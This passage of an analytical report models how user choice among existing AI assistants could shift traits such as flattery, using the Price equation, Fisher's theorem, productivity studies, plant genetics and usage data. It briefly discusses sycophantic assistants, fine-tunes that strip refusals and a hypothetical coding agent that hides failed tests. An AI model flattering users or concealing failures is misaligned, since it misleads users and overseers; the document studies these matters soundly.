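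| Weight it by A's starting share | 0.0175 | 0.0250 | None |
| Weight it by the average of the two | 0.01875 | 0.02375 | None |
| Weight it by A's starting share and report the overlap separately | 0.0200 | 0.0250 | −0.0025 |
| Compare the models' simple average with their weighted average | 0.0258 | 0.0167 | None |

Selection accounts for 41 to 61 per cent of the rise, depending on the method. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses starting-share weights in the Price equation. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, prefer reporting the overlap separately, but they recommend averaging the shares as a check when the data are noisy. For instance, if a factory overstates its hours of work, it will look bigger and less productive than it is. Similarly, an analyst who overcounts an assistant's replies would overstate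 its share and understate how often it flatters.

The method in the table's last row takes the simple average of the models, which rises from 0.400 to about 0.417, and attributes the rest of the change to shares. In *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit*, Melitz and Polanec extend this method to firms that open and close, and argue that the other methods mismeasure entry and exit. For a limit on variants, ending-share weights have the advantage of reflecting what people were using at year's end. But if a conclusion depends on the choice of weights, the evidence for it is weak.

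### Which effect dominates among firms

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, split productivity growth into within-firm and between-firm effects for about 36,000 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly between 2000 and 2007. They weighted firms by number of employees and averaged the shares at the start and end of each year. In the median industry, nearly all the growth came from change within firms. The between-firm effect accounted for 10 per cent of growth in France, 9 per cent in the United States, 6 per cent in Britain and −1 per cent in Germany.

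Selection had plenty of movement to act on. Foster and colleagues report that American employers create more than one job in ten each year and destroy more than one in ten, mostly within narrowly defined industries. A market can therefore have a lot of movement while selection on a particular trait stays weak, so heavy switching between AI assistants would not by itself show that selection was changing how they behave.

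Dosi and colleagues left out entry and exit because their data could not distinguish a firm that opened or closed from one with missing records. Their results also varied widely around the medians. In computers and electronics, the between-firm effect supplied 51 per cent of growth in Britain and about −3 per cent in Germany. They consider this effect an imprecise measure of selection, and they tested the relationship more directly by measuring how much of the variation in firms' sales growth was explained by productivity. In the median industry, the share was between 14 and 19 per cent. Almost all of that came from recent changes in productivity rather than its level.

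That last finding complicates the split. If customers respond to a firm's improvement, the improvement counts as learning and their response counts partly as selection, though both have the same cause. Similarly, an update that makes an assistant more flattering could change the average directly, then change it again by attracting users.

The balance differs in other studies. In those that Foster and colleagues review, change within plants supplied from 23 to 100 per cent of growth in multifactor productivity, which counts capital and materials as well as labour. The contribution of each source can also differ between traits of the same firms. *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2026) applies Melitz and Polanec's method to Chinese state-owned plants between 1999 and 2008. The exit of overstaffed plants supplied 11 per cent of the gain in how productively the sector used labour,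 but exits slightly reduced the gain for capital.

The size of either effect in factories is a poor guide to its size in AI, because a person can switch assistants in minutes and a developer can change an assistant for all its users overnight. Still, given the industrial studies, we can't assume that competition works mainly through selection.

### The trap of a one-period account

An analyst who starts an account on 1 January counts every model in use that day as standing variation, including any unsanctioned fine-tunes that appeared in December. If those fine-tunes gain users during the year, the analyst will attribute the resulting rise to selection among existing models, and new variants will appear to have contributed nothing.

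Suppose C was released the year before the example as an unsanctioned fine-tune of B. During the example year, selection adds 0.02 to average flattery, and all of this increase appears to come from standing variation. If a limit had blocked C, and its users had split between A and B in proportion to those models' shares, the average would have started the year at 0.275 instead of 0.34. With the same growth factors for A and B, scaled so that shares still add up to 1, selection would have raised the average only to 0.28. Blocking C a year earlier would therefore have lowered the starting average and prevented three quarters of this year's increase from selection.

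Holm shows that the length of the period analysed strongly affects results from real data. Danish productivity grew by 16.80 per cent between 2000 and 2008. He split this growth into its sources in two ways, first over the whole eight years, then year by year, adding up the yearly results.

| Source of growth, in percentage points | One eight-year account | Eight one-year accounts |
|---|---|---|
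| Selection among firms in the same industry | 4.76 | 17.19 |
| Selection among industries | 1.06 | 0.17 |
| Change within firms | 4.88 | −3.67 |
| Entry | 4.92 | −1.07 |
| Exit | 1.17 | 4.18 |

Entry contributes a substantial gain in the eight-year account but a small loss in the yearly accounts. New firms tend to be less productive than their industry, so they lower the average in the year they open. The weak ones soon close and the strong ones expand. In the yearly accounts, that sorting counts as exit and selection, because the newcomers have become existing firms. In the eight-year account, it counts as part of entry, because every survivor that opened after 2000 is still an entrant.

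Some of the 17.19 points may also reflect temporary success. If a firm has an unusually good year, hires more people and then returns to normal, yearly accounts record the hiring as selection and the decline as a loss within the firm. Foster and colleagues cite strong evidence that plants' productivity growth tends to fall back in this way.

Measuring over a longer period has the opposite problem. In the data on American factories that Foster and colleagues review, new factories held 1 per cent of employment after one year and 26 per cent after ten. AI developers replace their models much faster than companies replace factories, so nearly every model in use could be new after a few years. An analyst who treated them all as entrants would find almost no selection, even if users had switched models a lot in the meantime. An advocate of a limit could choose a long period and a critic a short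 one, and both would calculate correctly. Holm thinks researchers should arguably not compare results from periods of different lengths, and he leaves open which length is ideal.

A partial remedy is to keep yearly accounts but record where each model came from. The lineage records that Rana and Singh want for high-impact agents would help. In the example, an analyst who knew C's origin could report that C supplied 0.013 of the 0.02 attributed to selection. That figure still understates C's role, because A's contribution of 0.007 is measured against an average that C had raised. Without C, the two remaining assistants would have produced only 0.005.

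The trap isn't automatically an argument for limiting unsanctioned variants. If C had been an approved release, the limit would have let it through, and the same calculation would show how much a developer's past decision contributed. A limit that starts today also can't remove differences already in use. The one-period account gives a fair idea of how little the limit might achieve in its first year. It becomes less reliable with each later year, as variants that the limit would have stopped become part of the standing variation.

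## Working out how far selection can go among existing models

Even if a limit stopped every unsanctioned variant and developers released nothing new, average flattery could still rise, because people could keep switching to the more flattering of the assistants already on sale. An analyst who works out how far and how quickly it could rise learns how much values could change without new variation.

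### Fisher's theorem

The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. In its simplest form, it applies to types that copy themselves exactly in an unchanging environment. The population's average success then rises at a rate proportional to the variance in success, and stops rising once that variance is gone.

The theorem follows from the Price equation. Let w now be the growth factor of a model's total use instead of its share, so that its average, w̄, can differ from 1. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, writes the selection term in this form for a population of recipes for training AI models:

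change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

1. If every model stays exactly as it is, this term is the whole change.
2. The trait z can be anything measurable about a model, including its growth factor, so w can take the place of z.
3. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. The change in average growth is therefore Var(w) / w̄.

A variance can't be negative, so under these conditions the average growth rate never falls. It stops rising only when every model still in use grows at the same rate. Success here means only growth in use, so if people move to assistants that flatter them, average success rises along with average flattery.

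Suppose that nobody updates the three assistants from the last example and that their use keeps changing at first-year rates. A's use falls by a tenth every year, B's stays the same and C's grows by a quarter.

| Years elapsed | A's share | B's share | C's share | Average flattery | Average growth factor | Variance of growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.340 | 1.000 | 0.0175 |
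| 1 | 45% | 30% | 25% | 0.360 | 1.018 | 0.0198 |
| 4 | 29% | 27% | 44% | 0.429 | 1.080 | 0.0239 |
| 10 | 7% | 13% | 80% | 0.544 | 1.192 | 0.0138 |
| 14 | 2% | 6% | 92% | 0.579 | 1.227 | 0.0061 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 98% | 0.595 | 1.245 | 0.0014 |

The variance rises at first, because C starts small and its growth makes the market more evenly divided. It peaks after about four years, when average flattery is rising by 0.024 a year. C passes 90 per cent of use in year 14, and by then the yearly rise has shrunk to 0.006. The average cannot exceed C's value of 0.6.

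### The model that sets the ceiling

Average flattery ends at 0.6 only because C is both the most flattering assistant and the fastest-growing one. In general, selection moves the average to the fastest-growing model's trait value. If B had grown fastest, the average would have ended at 0.4, and if A had, it would have fallen to 0.2. For any market, an analyst can therefore take the highest trait value among the existing models as the worst case and the fastest-growing model's trait value as the forecast.

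Both figures depend on which models the analyst counts as existing. Suppose an old unsanctioned fine-tune, E, has 0.01 per cent of use, flatters in 90 per cent of its replies and grows by half every year. After 14 years it still has less than 1 per cent of use, but the average passes the supposed ceiling of 0.6 in year 20, and E overtakes C in year 42. A limit that bars only new variants would leave E in circulation, so the true ceiling would be 0.9 from the start. The table would still be nearly right for the first decade.

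Most forecasts need to cover only a few years, because developers would retire all three assistants long before year 14. At the yearly rates in the table, selection adds about 0.065 to average flattery in the first three years, a quarter of the distance to the ceiling. If the same growth factors applied monthly, the average would reach 0.565 within a year, and the ceiling would matter a great deal. Selection could also continue after A, B and C were retired, if their successors kept the same habits and growth rates.

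### The time a favoured model needs

When one model competes with a single rival, or with several that all grow at the same rate, a short formula replaces the table. Let p be the favoured model's share. Its odds, p/(1 − p), are its use divided by its rivals' use. Let s be its advantage, the natural logarithm of its growth factor minus the natural logarithm of its rivals' growth factor. For small advantages, s is close to the percentage difference in growth, so an s of 0.05 means growing about 5 per cent faster per period. In each period the odds grow by a factor of e to the power s, so the logarithm of the odds rises by s. The time to go from a share of p0 to a share of p1 is therefore:

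t = ln[p1(1 − p0) / (p0(1 − p1))] / s

The table gives the number of periods a favoured model needs to reach 90 per cent of use.

| Starting share | s = 0.05 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 228 | 114 | 38 |
| 1% | 136 | 68 | 23 |
| 10% | 88 | 44 | 15 |
| 30% | 61 | 30 | 10 |

Halving a model's advantage, s, doubles the time it takes to reach 90 per cent of use. The starting share has a weaker effect. At the same s, a model that starts with 1 per cent of use takes only a little over twice as long as one that starts with 30 per cent. A large advantage can therefore outweigh a small starting share. For example, a variant that starts at 0.01 per cent with an s of 0.3 reaches 90 per cent in 38 periods, while a model that starts at 30 per cent with an s of 0.05 takes 61.

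C faces two rivals with different growth rates, so the formula gives only lower and upper limits on the time C takes to go from 20 to 90 per cent. C would take 10.9 years if both rivals shrank as A does, and 16.1 years if both held steady as B does. The true figure is between 13 and 14 years.

### Selection among a fixed set of types when luck plays a part

Growth rates in a real market vary from one period to the next. In their paper on coexistence, Lo and Zhao prove what happens to a finite set of AI types when chance events affect them. Each type is a lineage, a group of AI systems that share weights and infrastructure. In each lineage, a fixed proportion of systems provides a service to people, which slows those systems' own growth in normal times. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, hits every system at once, and people then restore the ones that helped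 them.

The lemma has three parts. First, the logarithm of one lineage's size relative to another's, divided by the number of generations, settles at the difference between their long-run growth rates. Random fluctuations in the logarithm grow only with the square root of the number of generations, so luck matters less over time. Second, if the set includes the type with the highest long-run growth rate, the population's average converges on that type. Third, if that type starts at a fraction z0 of a rival's size, the average number of generations it needs to catch up is at least ln(1/z0) divided by its growth advantage.

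Lo and Zhao illustrate the process with six equally common lineages, in which 100, 75, 50, 25, 10 and 0 per cent of the systems help people. Shocks occur in 5 per cent of generations, and helping uses a tenth of a system's resources. The lineage that never helps disappears at the first shock, because nobody restores it. After that, runs of shocks favour the more helpful lineages and long quiet stretches the less helpful ones. Over 200 generations, the lineage in which half the systems help becomes the most common, so the average share of systems that help rises from 43 per cent towards 50.

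Selection between similar types is very slow with these parameters. Lo and Zhao's growth formula gives the 50 per cent lineage an advantage of only about 0.005 per generation over the 75 per cent one. If the 50 per cent lineage started at a tenth of the other's size, it would need at least 455 generations on average to catch up. A generation in their model is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts from three months to a year, so catching up would take more than a century.

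Another of their simulations is more worrying. It begins with 101 lineages that have evolved for 40 generations while people penalised unhelpful systems, and then the penalties end. Over the next 50 AI generations, about one human generation, an average of at least 87 per cent of systems still help people in each of the three cases examined. But the long-run figures are 48, 38 and 20 per cent, and the lowest is below the one third that people need to survive in that version of the model. No new lineages appear during the simulation, so it supports the objection that standing variation alone is enough for a population to change greatly for the worse. However, the median time to approach the long-run figure ranges from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, and Lo and Zhao regard their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Over such a long time, new variants would almost certainly arrive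 and change the outcome.

### Johannsen's beans

In 1903 the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen published the classic demonstration that selection stops working when there is no genetic variation left, based on experiments with beans. Bean plants usually fertilise themselves, so the descendants of a single plant are almost identical genetically. Johannsen called such a family a pure line, and he raised 19 of them from a mixed lot of seed. When he chose heavy beans from the mixed lot, the next generation was heavier on average, because his picks came mostly from the heavier lines. But within one pure line, the offspring of the heaviest and lightest beans weighed the same on average.

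Beans within a line differed only because some had grown in better conditions, and their offspring did not inherit the difference. Selection in the mixed lot had worked by sorting the lines, just as users' choices sort A, B and C, so it had no further effect once a single line remained.

The distinction between inherited and temporary differences applies to AI too. Suppose two offices use the same assistant with the same instructions, and one office gets more flattery because its staff keep asking for opinions on their own work. If that office signs up more staff, recorded flattery will rise. But the assistant is the same in both offices, and no version or fine-tune made from it will inherit the difference. An analyst has to compare models on the same requests, or part of the standing variation they measure will be differences between users.

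### Why existing variants have a head start

Johannsen's experiment shows where selection stops when no new variants enter a population. It doesn't show whether a population that does receive new variants still adapts mostly through old ones. In *Soft Sweeps* (2005), the population geneticists Joachim Hermisson and Pleuni Pennings calculated when a population facing a new environment is more likely to adapt through existing variants than through new mutations.

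The main advantage of existing variants is that they are less likely to be lost by chance. By a standard approximation, a new mutation that raises an organism's success by 1 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading, because the few organisms that carry it at first will probably die out by chance. If the population already contains 100 copies, the chance that at least one of them spreads is about 87 per cent. Hermisson and Pennings found that existing variation is the more likely source of adaptation when the advantage is weak, and also when both the advantage and the mutation rate are high.

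Like a new mutation, a new fine-tune may be slightly better than its parent and still disappear, because nobody notices it among thousands of others. An assistant with a third of the market can't disappear that way. The argument is weaker for a fine-tune with a large advantage, and weaker still if its maker can promote it in ways that have no equivalent for mutations, such as advertising it or paying a software firm to adopt it.

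Hermisson and Pennings also studied what they called soft sweeps, in which several copies of a useful variant, with separate histories, spread together. In a hard sweep, all the copies descend from one recent original. The two kinds of sweep leave different traces in the genes, which biologists use to work out where an adaptation came from.

### Evidence from three plants

Breeders treat an inbred line of maize as genetically uniform. In *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response*, Durand, Tenaillon and colleagues (2010) tested how far selection could change such a line, starting from two commercial seed lots. From each lot they bred an early-flowering and a late-flowering population, keeping the ten most extreme plants in every generation and fertilising each with its own pollen. After seven generations, three of the four populations had responded, although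 by Johannsen's reasoning very little should have changed. Unselected plants of one line, F252, flowered on day 22 of the study's scale, while plants in the late population bred from it flowered between days 21 and 34.

Part of the response came from a variant already in the seed. The researchers found it in only one of the 31 plants they tested from the original F252 lot, yet it explained 35 per cent of the variation in flowering time within the late population. The best-fitting statistical model also required a steady supply of new mutations, at a higher rate than biologists had measured in most other species. The experiment therefore supports both sides, because a supposedly uniform population contained enough hidden variation for rapid change, and new variation also contributed within seven generations.

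The maize result also shows the risk of leaving rarely used models out of the count. An analyst who lists only the twenty most popular assistants could easily miss a fine-tune like E, which sets the ceiling despite its tiny share.

For decades, farmers across Europe have sprayed blackgrass, a weed that grows among cereals, with herbicides, and resistant plants have spread widely. Kersten, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Standing genetic variation fuels rapid evolution of herbicide resistance in blackgrass*, studied 47 populations from nine countries. Farmers suspected resistance in 44 of them, and the other three were susceptible populations for comparison. The researchers sequenced the gene for an enzyme that several herbicides attack and found resistance mutations in 27 populations. In 23 of these, at least two versions of the gene carried resistance. In 14, the same mutation had arisen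 independently on different versions, and one field contained ten resistant versions with separate origins.

This pattern indicates soft sweeps, but it doesn't prove that the mutations were older than the herbicides. Hermisson and Pennings showed that new mutations can also produce soft sweeps if they arise often enough. Kersten and colleagues therefore compared their data with mathematical models and computer simulations. They concluded that most of the independent resistance mutations probably came from standing variation, with only a minor role for new ones. The result depends partly on population size, because a larger population both stores more old variants and produces more new ones. The researchers estimated roughly 30,000 to 42,000 breeding plants per population, but they think these estimates are too low.

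Before spraying began, herbicide resistance was of little use to blackgrass, and some of the mutations behind it probably harmed the plants. Spraying made those mutations useful. A change in the AI market could similarly favour a trait that had been irrelevant. Suppose an online shop begins to rank assistants by how highly users rate each conversation. Flattery would then help an assistant more than before, and the most flattering assistants already on sale could gain users immediately.

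Stearns, Zhou and Fenster (2025), in *Scaling the fitness effects of mutations*, compared existing variation with variation from new mutations in *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant widely used in genetics. They planted six natural strains in a Maryland field, along with mutant lines made by chemically treating seeds of two of those strains. They used survival and dry weight to estimate how well each plant did. The variance among the six strains was 4,563 times the variance that new mutations would add per generation in one of the treated strains, and 8,530 times in the other. Mutation alone would need thousands of generations to produce as much variance as already existed among the strains.

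Stearns and colleagues conclude that mutation is fast enough to contribute to local adaptation, even though the ratio seems to strongly support the objection. They found that new mutations were often beneficial, and they estimate that mutation could bring the poorly adapted strain level with the better one in about 3,400 generations. The ratio also overstates the effect of standing variation, because the six strains came from places as far apart as Sweden, Missouri and Cape Verde and would not normally all grow in one field. A market for AI models is more like the researchers' plot than a normal field, since a person can usually choose among models from many developers.

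Such a large ratio is unlikely to hold for AI, because developers can make big, planned changes. The variance in flattery among A, B and C is 0.0244. If each new version typically flattered one percentage point more or less than its predecessor, a round of releases would add a variance of 0.0001, and it would take 244 rounds to add as much variance as there is now. If the typical difference were five points, ten rounds would be enough.

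### Experiments that favour new mutations

Some of the biological evidence suggests that new variation matters as well as standing variation. Malusare, Zilio and Fronhofer (2022), in *Evolution of thermal performance curves*, screened 7,561 publications on adaptation to temperature and kept 47 studies in which researchers had held a population at a chosen temperature for more than one generation and measured how its fitness changed. The populations generally adapted, and the effects tended to be stronger in single-celled organisms. Researchers often start microbial populations from a single clone, so any adaptation has to come from new mutations. If the strongest responses occur in populations that started with almost no variation, new variation can't be a minor source of adaptation.

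The comparison has a serious weakness, however. Studies that relied on new mutations nearly always used asexual organisms, and studies that began with standing variation nearly always used sexual ones. The correlation between the source of variation and the mode of reproduction was 0.98. The source was also correlated, at 0.92, with whether the researchers compared the evolved population with its ancestors or with a control population kept at the old temperature. Malusare and colleagues couldn't separate these factors, so they left reproduction and type of comparison out of their analysis. Any difference they attribute to the source of variation could therefore come from either of the other two.

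Laboratory populations of microbes can also be much larger than populations of plants or animals, and a larger population produces more mutations in each generation. An experimenter could separate the explanations by starting some populations of one species from a single clone and others from a mixture of clones, then selecting both at the same temperature for the same number of generations.

AI resembles both kinds of organism. People can copy a model exactly and easily, as a microbe copies itself, and thousands of people can try modifications at once. A merge combines two models much as sex combines two parents, and the market already contains varied models from many developers. The biological studies can't settle whether standing or new variation matters more for AI, but they suggest that standing variation should dominate over short periods in a varied market, and new variation over long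 periods or in a market where the models are nearly alike.

### Selection among small language models

Dalla Riva tested selection on real but very small language models, trained on programs written in Lisp, a programming language that uses many brackets. Each model had a training recipe whose inherited trait was the proportion of the training code that kept its brackets. When that proportion was zero, the model saw the same code with all the brackets removed. After training, each model had to predict code with correct brackets and code with shuffled brackets. Its score was how much better it predicted the correct code.

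Models trained without brackets scored about zero, those trained with a tenth of the code with brackets scored 0.46, and those trained with all of it scored 0.78. Dalla Riva then let a population of recipes evolve under the Wright–Fisher model, a standard scheme in which each generation replaces the last and recipes with better scores are more likely to become parents. Over 25 generations, the average proportion of code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89, with some setbacks. In a second task, the training text included a label for whether the brackets balanced, and the average rose from 0.46 to 0.92.

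The experiment confirms that choosing among language models by their performance can quickly change an inherited trait in the population. It is weaker evidence of how far selection can go without new variation, because the Wright–Fisher scheme lets offspring differ slightly from their parents and the paper gives no mutation rate. The trait was also a way of teaching a coding skill, and models were selected using a fixed test, not by people who preferred them for being pleasant or cheap.

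Dalla Riva doubts that commercial markets meet the theory's assumptions, and considers them more plausible in controlled populations of small models. Some departures from these assumptions matter little. For example, engineers who improve models deliberately or borrow ideas from rivals may reach the same result sooner. Departures are more serious when a model's success depends heavily on which other models are common, when the tasks people want done change quickly, or when engineers change their goals.

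Each of these problems would also make the forecast for A, B and C wrong. Suppose that users tire of C's flattery as it becomes common, so that C stops gaining on B once it has 60 per cent of the market. A still loses users to both, and the market settles with C at 60 per cent and B at 40. Average flattery ends at 0.52 instead of 0.6. Selection stops there because it depends on differences in growth, and B and C now grow at the same rate even though one still flatters more than the other.

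Tastes could also reverse. Suppose that after 14 years people begin to prefer frank assistants, so that A grows by a quarter each year and the others shrink by a tenth. A would still have about 2 per cent of the market then, and would need about 18 more years to reach 90 per cent. If its developer had already withdrawn it, users' choices among B and C could never bring average flattery below 0.4, and any further improvement would have to come from a new model.

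## Measuring selection among released models

The forecasts for A, B and C used invented growth rates and flattery scores. To estimate the selection term for real models, an analyst needs a trait score for each version and its share of use at two dates, which gives its growth factor. Good records of use now exist for a few platforms. Evidence on whether people choose models for their conduct comes mostly from experiments, which have conflicting results.

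### How fast shares change

OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to any of several hundred models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, focusing on the year to November 2025. The team came from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Shares changed quickly during that year. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, came to handle about a third of all tokens. The share handled by Chinese open-weight models rose from a low of 1.2 per cent in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models handled over half of all open-weight traffic. A year later, no open-weight model handled more than a quarter of that traffic, and several new models had become heavily used within weeks of release.

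Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used more detailed OpenRouter records to study share prices. Their data cover 380 trillion tokens from January 2024 to April 2026 and record each anonymous account's daily use of each model. In the last week of the data, open-weight models accounted for 48 per cent of tokens but only 15 per cent of spending. Closed models, which customers can reach only through a company's service, accounted for the rest of both.

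Borri and colleagues also counted how many of the ten most used models and the ten most used developers were still in the top ten 12 weeks later. They averaged these counts over the last 90 days of the data.

| Measure of use | Models still in the top ten | Developers still in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 80% | 90% |
| Tokens | 35% | 85% |
| Dollars spent | 35% | 80% |

Whether ranked by tokens or dollars, about two thirds of the leading models dropped out of the top ten within three months, while most of the leading developers stayed. Much of this turnover was probably new versions replacing old ones from the same developer, which counts as transmission rather than selection if the unit is the model family. The table isn't enough to determine how much was transmission and how much was selection, because a developer can lose half its share and still be in the top ten.

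Newer versions don't always replace older ones. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models that companies host for customers. They used requests sampled in the last three months of 2025 by AI Ping, a service their own company runs. Of the 16 model families they display, the largest received 32.0 per cent of requests and the top five received 87.4 per cent. But Qwen2.5-72B was still noticeably used after its developer released later Qwen models, and newer DeepSeek versions had not fully replaced DeepSeek-V3 and R1. Li and colleagues suggest that firms stay with a version that has passed their own tests, though they acknowledge that they can't prove this from a snapshot.

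The sample comes from one platform and leaves out closed models. Still, old versions that stay in use add to standing variation. When a developer improves an open-weight model's conduct, average conduct improves only to the extent that customers move to the new version.

### How many people stay, and how many use several models

Borri and colleagues followed accounts for 12 weeks after they first used a model. In the twelfth week, 5.4 per cent of accounts that had tried a closed model were still using it, compared with 4.8 per cent for open-weight models. Many first uses were trials, since half of all accounts were active on three days or fewer. Users who moved to a newer version from the same developer were also counted as lost. Across five leading developers, between 6 and 13 per cent of new accounts were still using one of the developer's models in the twelfth week, with Anthropic highest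 at 12.8 per cent and Meta at 6.4 per cent.

Retention produces selection only if it differs between models. Low retention or heavy switching alone is not enough. Retention differed by only 0.6 percentage points between open and closed models, so the large movements between those two groups probably came from how many people tried the models and how heavily they used them. The retention gap between Anthropic and Meta is big enough to change shares, but the records don't show whether conduct contributed to it.

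Aubakirova and colleagues found much higher retention in some groups. About 40 per cent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were active in the fifth month. These figures cover early users of two successful models and count anyone active at any time in the month, whereas Borri and colleagues pooled every first use of every model and counted by the week. Aubakirova and colleagues think early users stay when a model is the first to do a job they need, because they then build their systems around it. If so, a model's capability at launch could protect its share for months, and its conduct would have to be fairly bad to drive those users away.

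Many people also use more than one assistant. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 237 users in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete data, 82.4 per cent had used two or more assistants in the previous six months, and 52.9 per cent had used three or more. The researchers recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and about four in five respondents used AI daily, so the general public probably uses fewer assistants.

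On OpenRouter, 60 per cent of accounts had used at least two models, but the median account sent 93 per cent of its tokens to the model it used most, so people who use several models may still do most of their work with one. When people already have several assistants, they can move one task at a time, so each model's share of use can change without anyone cancelling a subscription.

An estimate of selection from OpenRouter also can't stand in for one from consumer apps, because OpenRouter's users are unusual. Borri and colleagues estimate that it handles about 2 per cent of the world's AI tokens, and they warn that its data probably overrepresent developers and sophisticated users. DeepSeek's models, for example, handled more OpenRouter tokens in the year to November 2025 than those of any other open-weight developer. But in the consumer survey reported in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy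 in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), fewer than half of respondents had heard of DeepSeek, compared with 98.9 per cent for ChatGPT and 95.8 per cent for Gemini. At most about 1 per cent used DeepSeek as their main assistant.

### The reasons people give

Awan and colleagues asked people to rate nine reasons for adopting each assistant, on a scale from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's users rated its interface highest, at 4.06. Claude's users rated its suitability for their work highest, at 3.84, closely followed by the quality of its answers. DeepSeek's users rated recommendations from other people at 4.02. Habit seems to matter too. People whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 for people who came to it from another assistant.

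Only one of the nine reasons, content policy, concerned conduct. It was the top reason for one assistant, Grok, whose users rated it 3.69. The researchers conclude that Grok attracts people who find other assistants too restrictive. Only 26 people rated it, so the figure is imprecise, but it is evidence that a value trait can draw users directly.

When Awan and colleagues asked an open question about the most frustrating limitation of AI assistants, 22.4 per cent of the 170 answers mentioned invented facts and 15.3 per cent mentioned censorship, such as refusals of reasonable requests. Only 2.9 per cent, or five people, mentioned flattery. Users may select against caution more strongly than for or against flattery, because refusals interrupt their work while flattery can pass unnoticed or be welcome. This matters for a limit on unsanctioned variants because people fine-tune some models to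 remove refusals.

Price and promotion also affect which models people use. When some consumer apps offered xAI's model free of charge in late 2025, its OpenRouter traffic changed from overwhelmingly programming to a broader mix, which Aubakirova and colleagues attribute to an influx of ordinary users. Among 69 people paying for ChatGPT, Awan and colleagues found that 20.3 per cent said they would move to a competitor if the price rose by a quarter. But people don't always do what they say they would, and the evidence from actual use is less definite. For open-weight models on OpenRouter, Borri and colleagues found that a 1 per cent higher price was associated with about 1.2 per cent less use, after allowing for lasting differences between models and between dates. When they compared only companies hosting the same model on the same day, the effect disappeared.

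A model's share also depends on demand for the kind of work it is used for. Programming and technology made up more than 80 per cent of Claude's traffic on OpenRouter, while role-play and casual chat often made up over two thirds of DeepSeek's. If demand for coding grows faster than demand for role-play, Claude will gain share even if nobody switches assistants. To measure choice between models, an analyst should compute the covariance separately for each kind of task, as Holm did for each industry.

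### Experiments with flattering assistants

Truthfulness is among the traits people most often say they want from AI, according to *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026). Their preferences after using an assistant can differ. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated replies from a sycophantic AI, one that flatters users or agrees with them too readily, 9 per cent higher in quality than replies from a non-sycophantic one. The result held whether participants considered hypothetical situations or talked to the AI live, and across scenarios and participant traits.

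*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tested people's choices directly, because somebody who rates a model highly might still choose another. Its 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

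If the three AIs had each started with a third of the market and everyone had then moved as these participants did, the sycophantic AI would have had a growth factor of 1.64, compared with 1.25 for C in the earlier example. Conduct alone would not move a real market that far, but it was enough to sway people in this experiment, which removed most of the other differences between AIs.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found the opposite preference. Participants made decisions with help from a chatbot, which the researchers had made more sycophantic than usual for some of them. Participants then chose whether to keep the same chatbot or switch to a different one for a future task, without knowing which model or instructions they had been using. The researchers acted on some of these choices, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. People liked the extra-sycophantic chatbot less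 than the ordinary one. They also chose GPT-5.2 over the older GPT-4o by 5.6 percentage points, which the paper interprets as newer models becoming more appealing without becoming more sycophantic.

The two choice experiments are compatible if people like some flattery but not too much. One compared a flattering AI with two that flattered less, and the other compared an ordinary chatbot with one that flattered more. People may prefer about as much flattery as current assistants provide. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* notes that its results are consistent with companies having already adjusted their models to users' tastes.

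When users prefer a middle level of a trait, the covariance between growth and the trait can be zero even if selection is strong. Suppose three assistants flatter in 10, 30 and 50 per cent of replies and start with equal shares. Users like 30 per cent best, so the middle assistant has a growth factor of 1.2 and the other two have 0.9. Average flattery stays at 30 per cent because the assistants at the two extremes lose equal shares. Selection still reduces the variation in flattery, and it would quickly pull the average back if a developer moved it. An analyst should therefore plot growth against the trait before relying on a straight line.

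The experiments partly support the objection's premise about deployment choices. They show that a model's conduct can affect whether people choose it when little else differs, but their results differ on whether current levels of flattery make people more or less likely to choose a model. They also measure what people want after brief conversations, whereas someone who has used an assistant for a year may have grown tired of praise or come to depend on it. The experiments do not test concealed errors.

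### Choices by firms, governments and software

Procurement decisions are useful evidence because a single contract can move thousands of users and buyers often have to give reasons. But they show selection on a model's conduct only if conduct was the reason. If a bank drops a coding agent after discovering that it hid failed tests, the bank is selecting against concealment. A ministry that bans an assistant because the developer stores data abroad is selecting on data storage, even though the ban changes the assistant's share of use and may change the average level of flattery across the models in use.

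For each case, an analyst should record what the buyer objected to, how much use moved and which model replaced the old one, then run the same test on the replacement. If the bank's new agent hides failed tests just as often, the bank has punished a developer without improving the average. Press reports are also a biased sample because they cover cancelled contracts more than renewed ones. A buyer that saw the same fault but stayed because of the price would not be counted. To correct for this, a researcher could sample contracts as they come up for renewal and ask every buyer what it considered.

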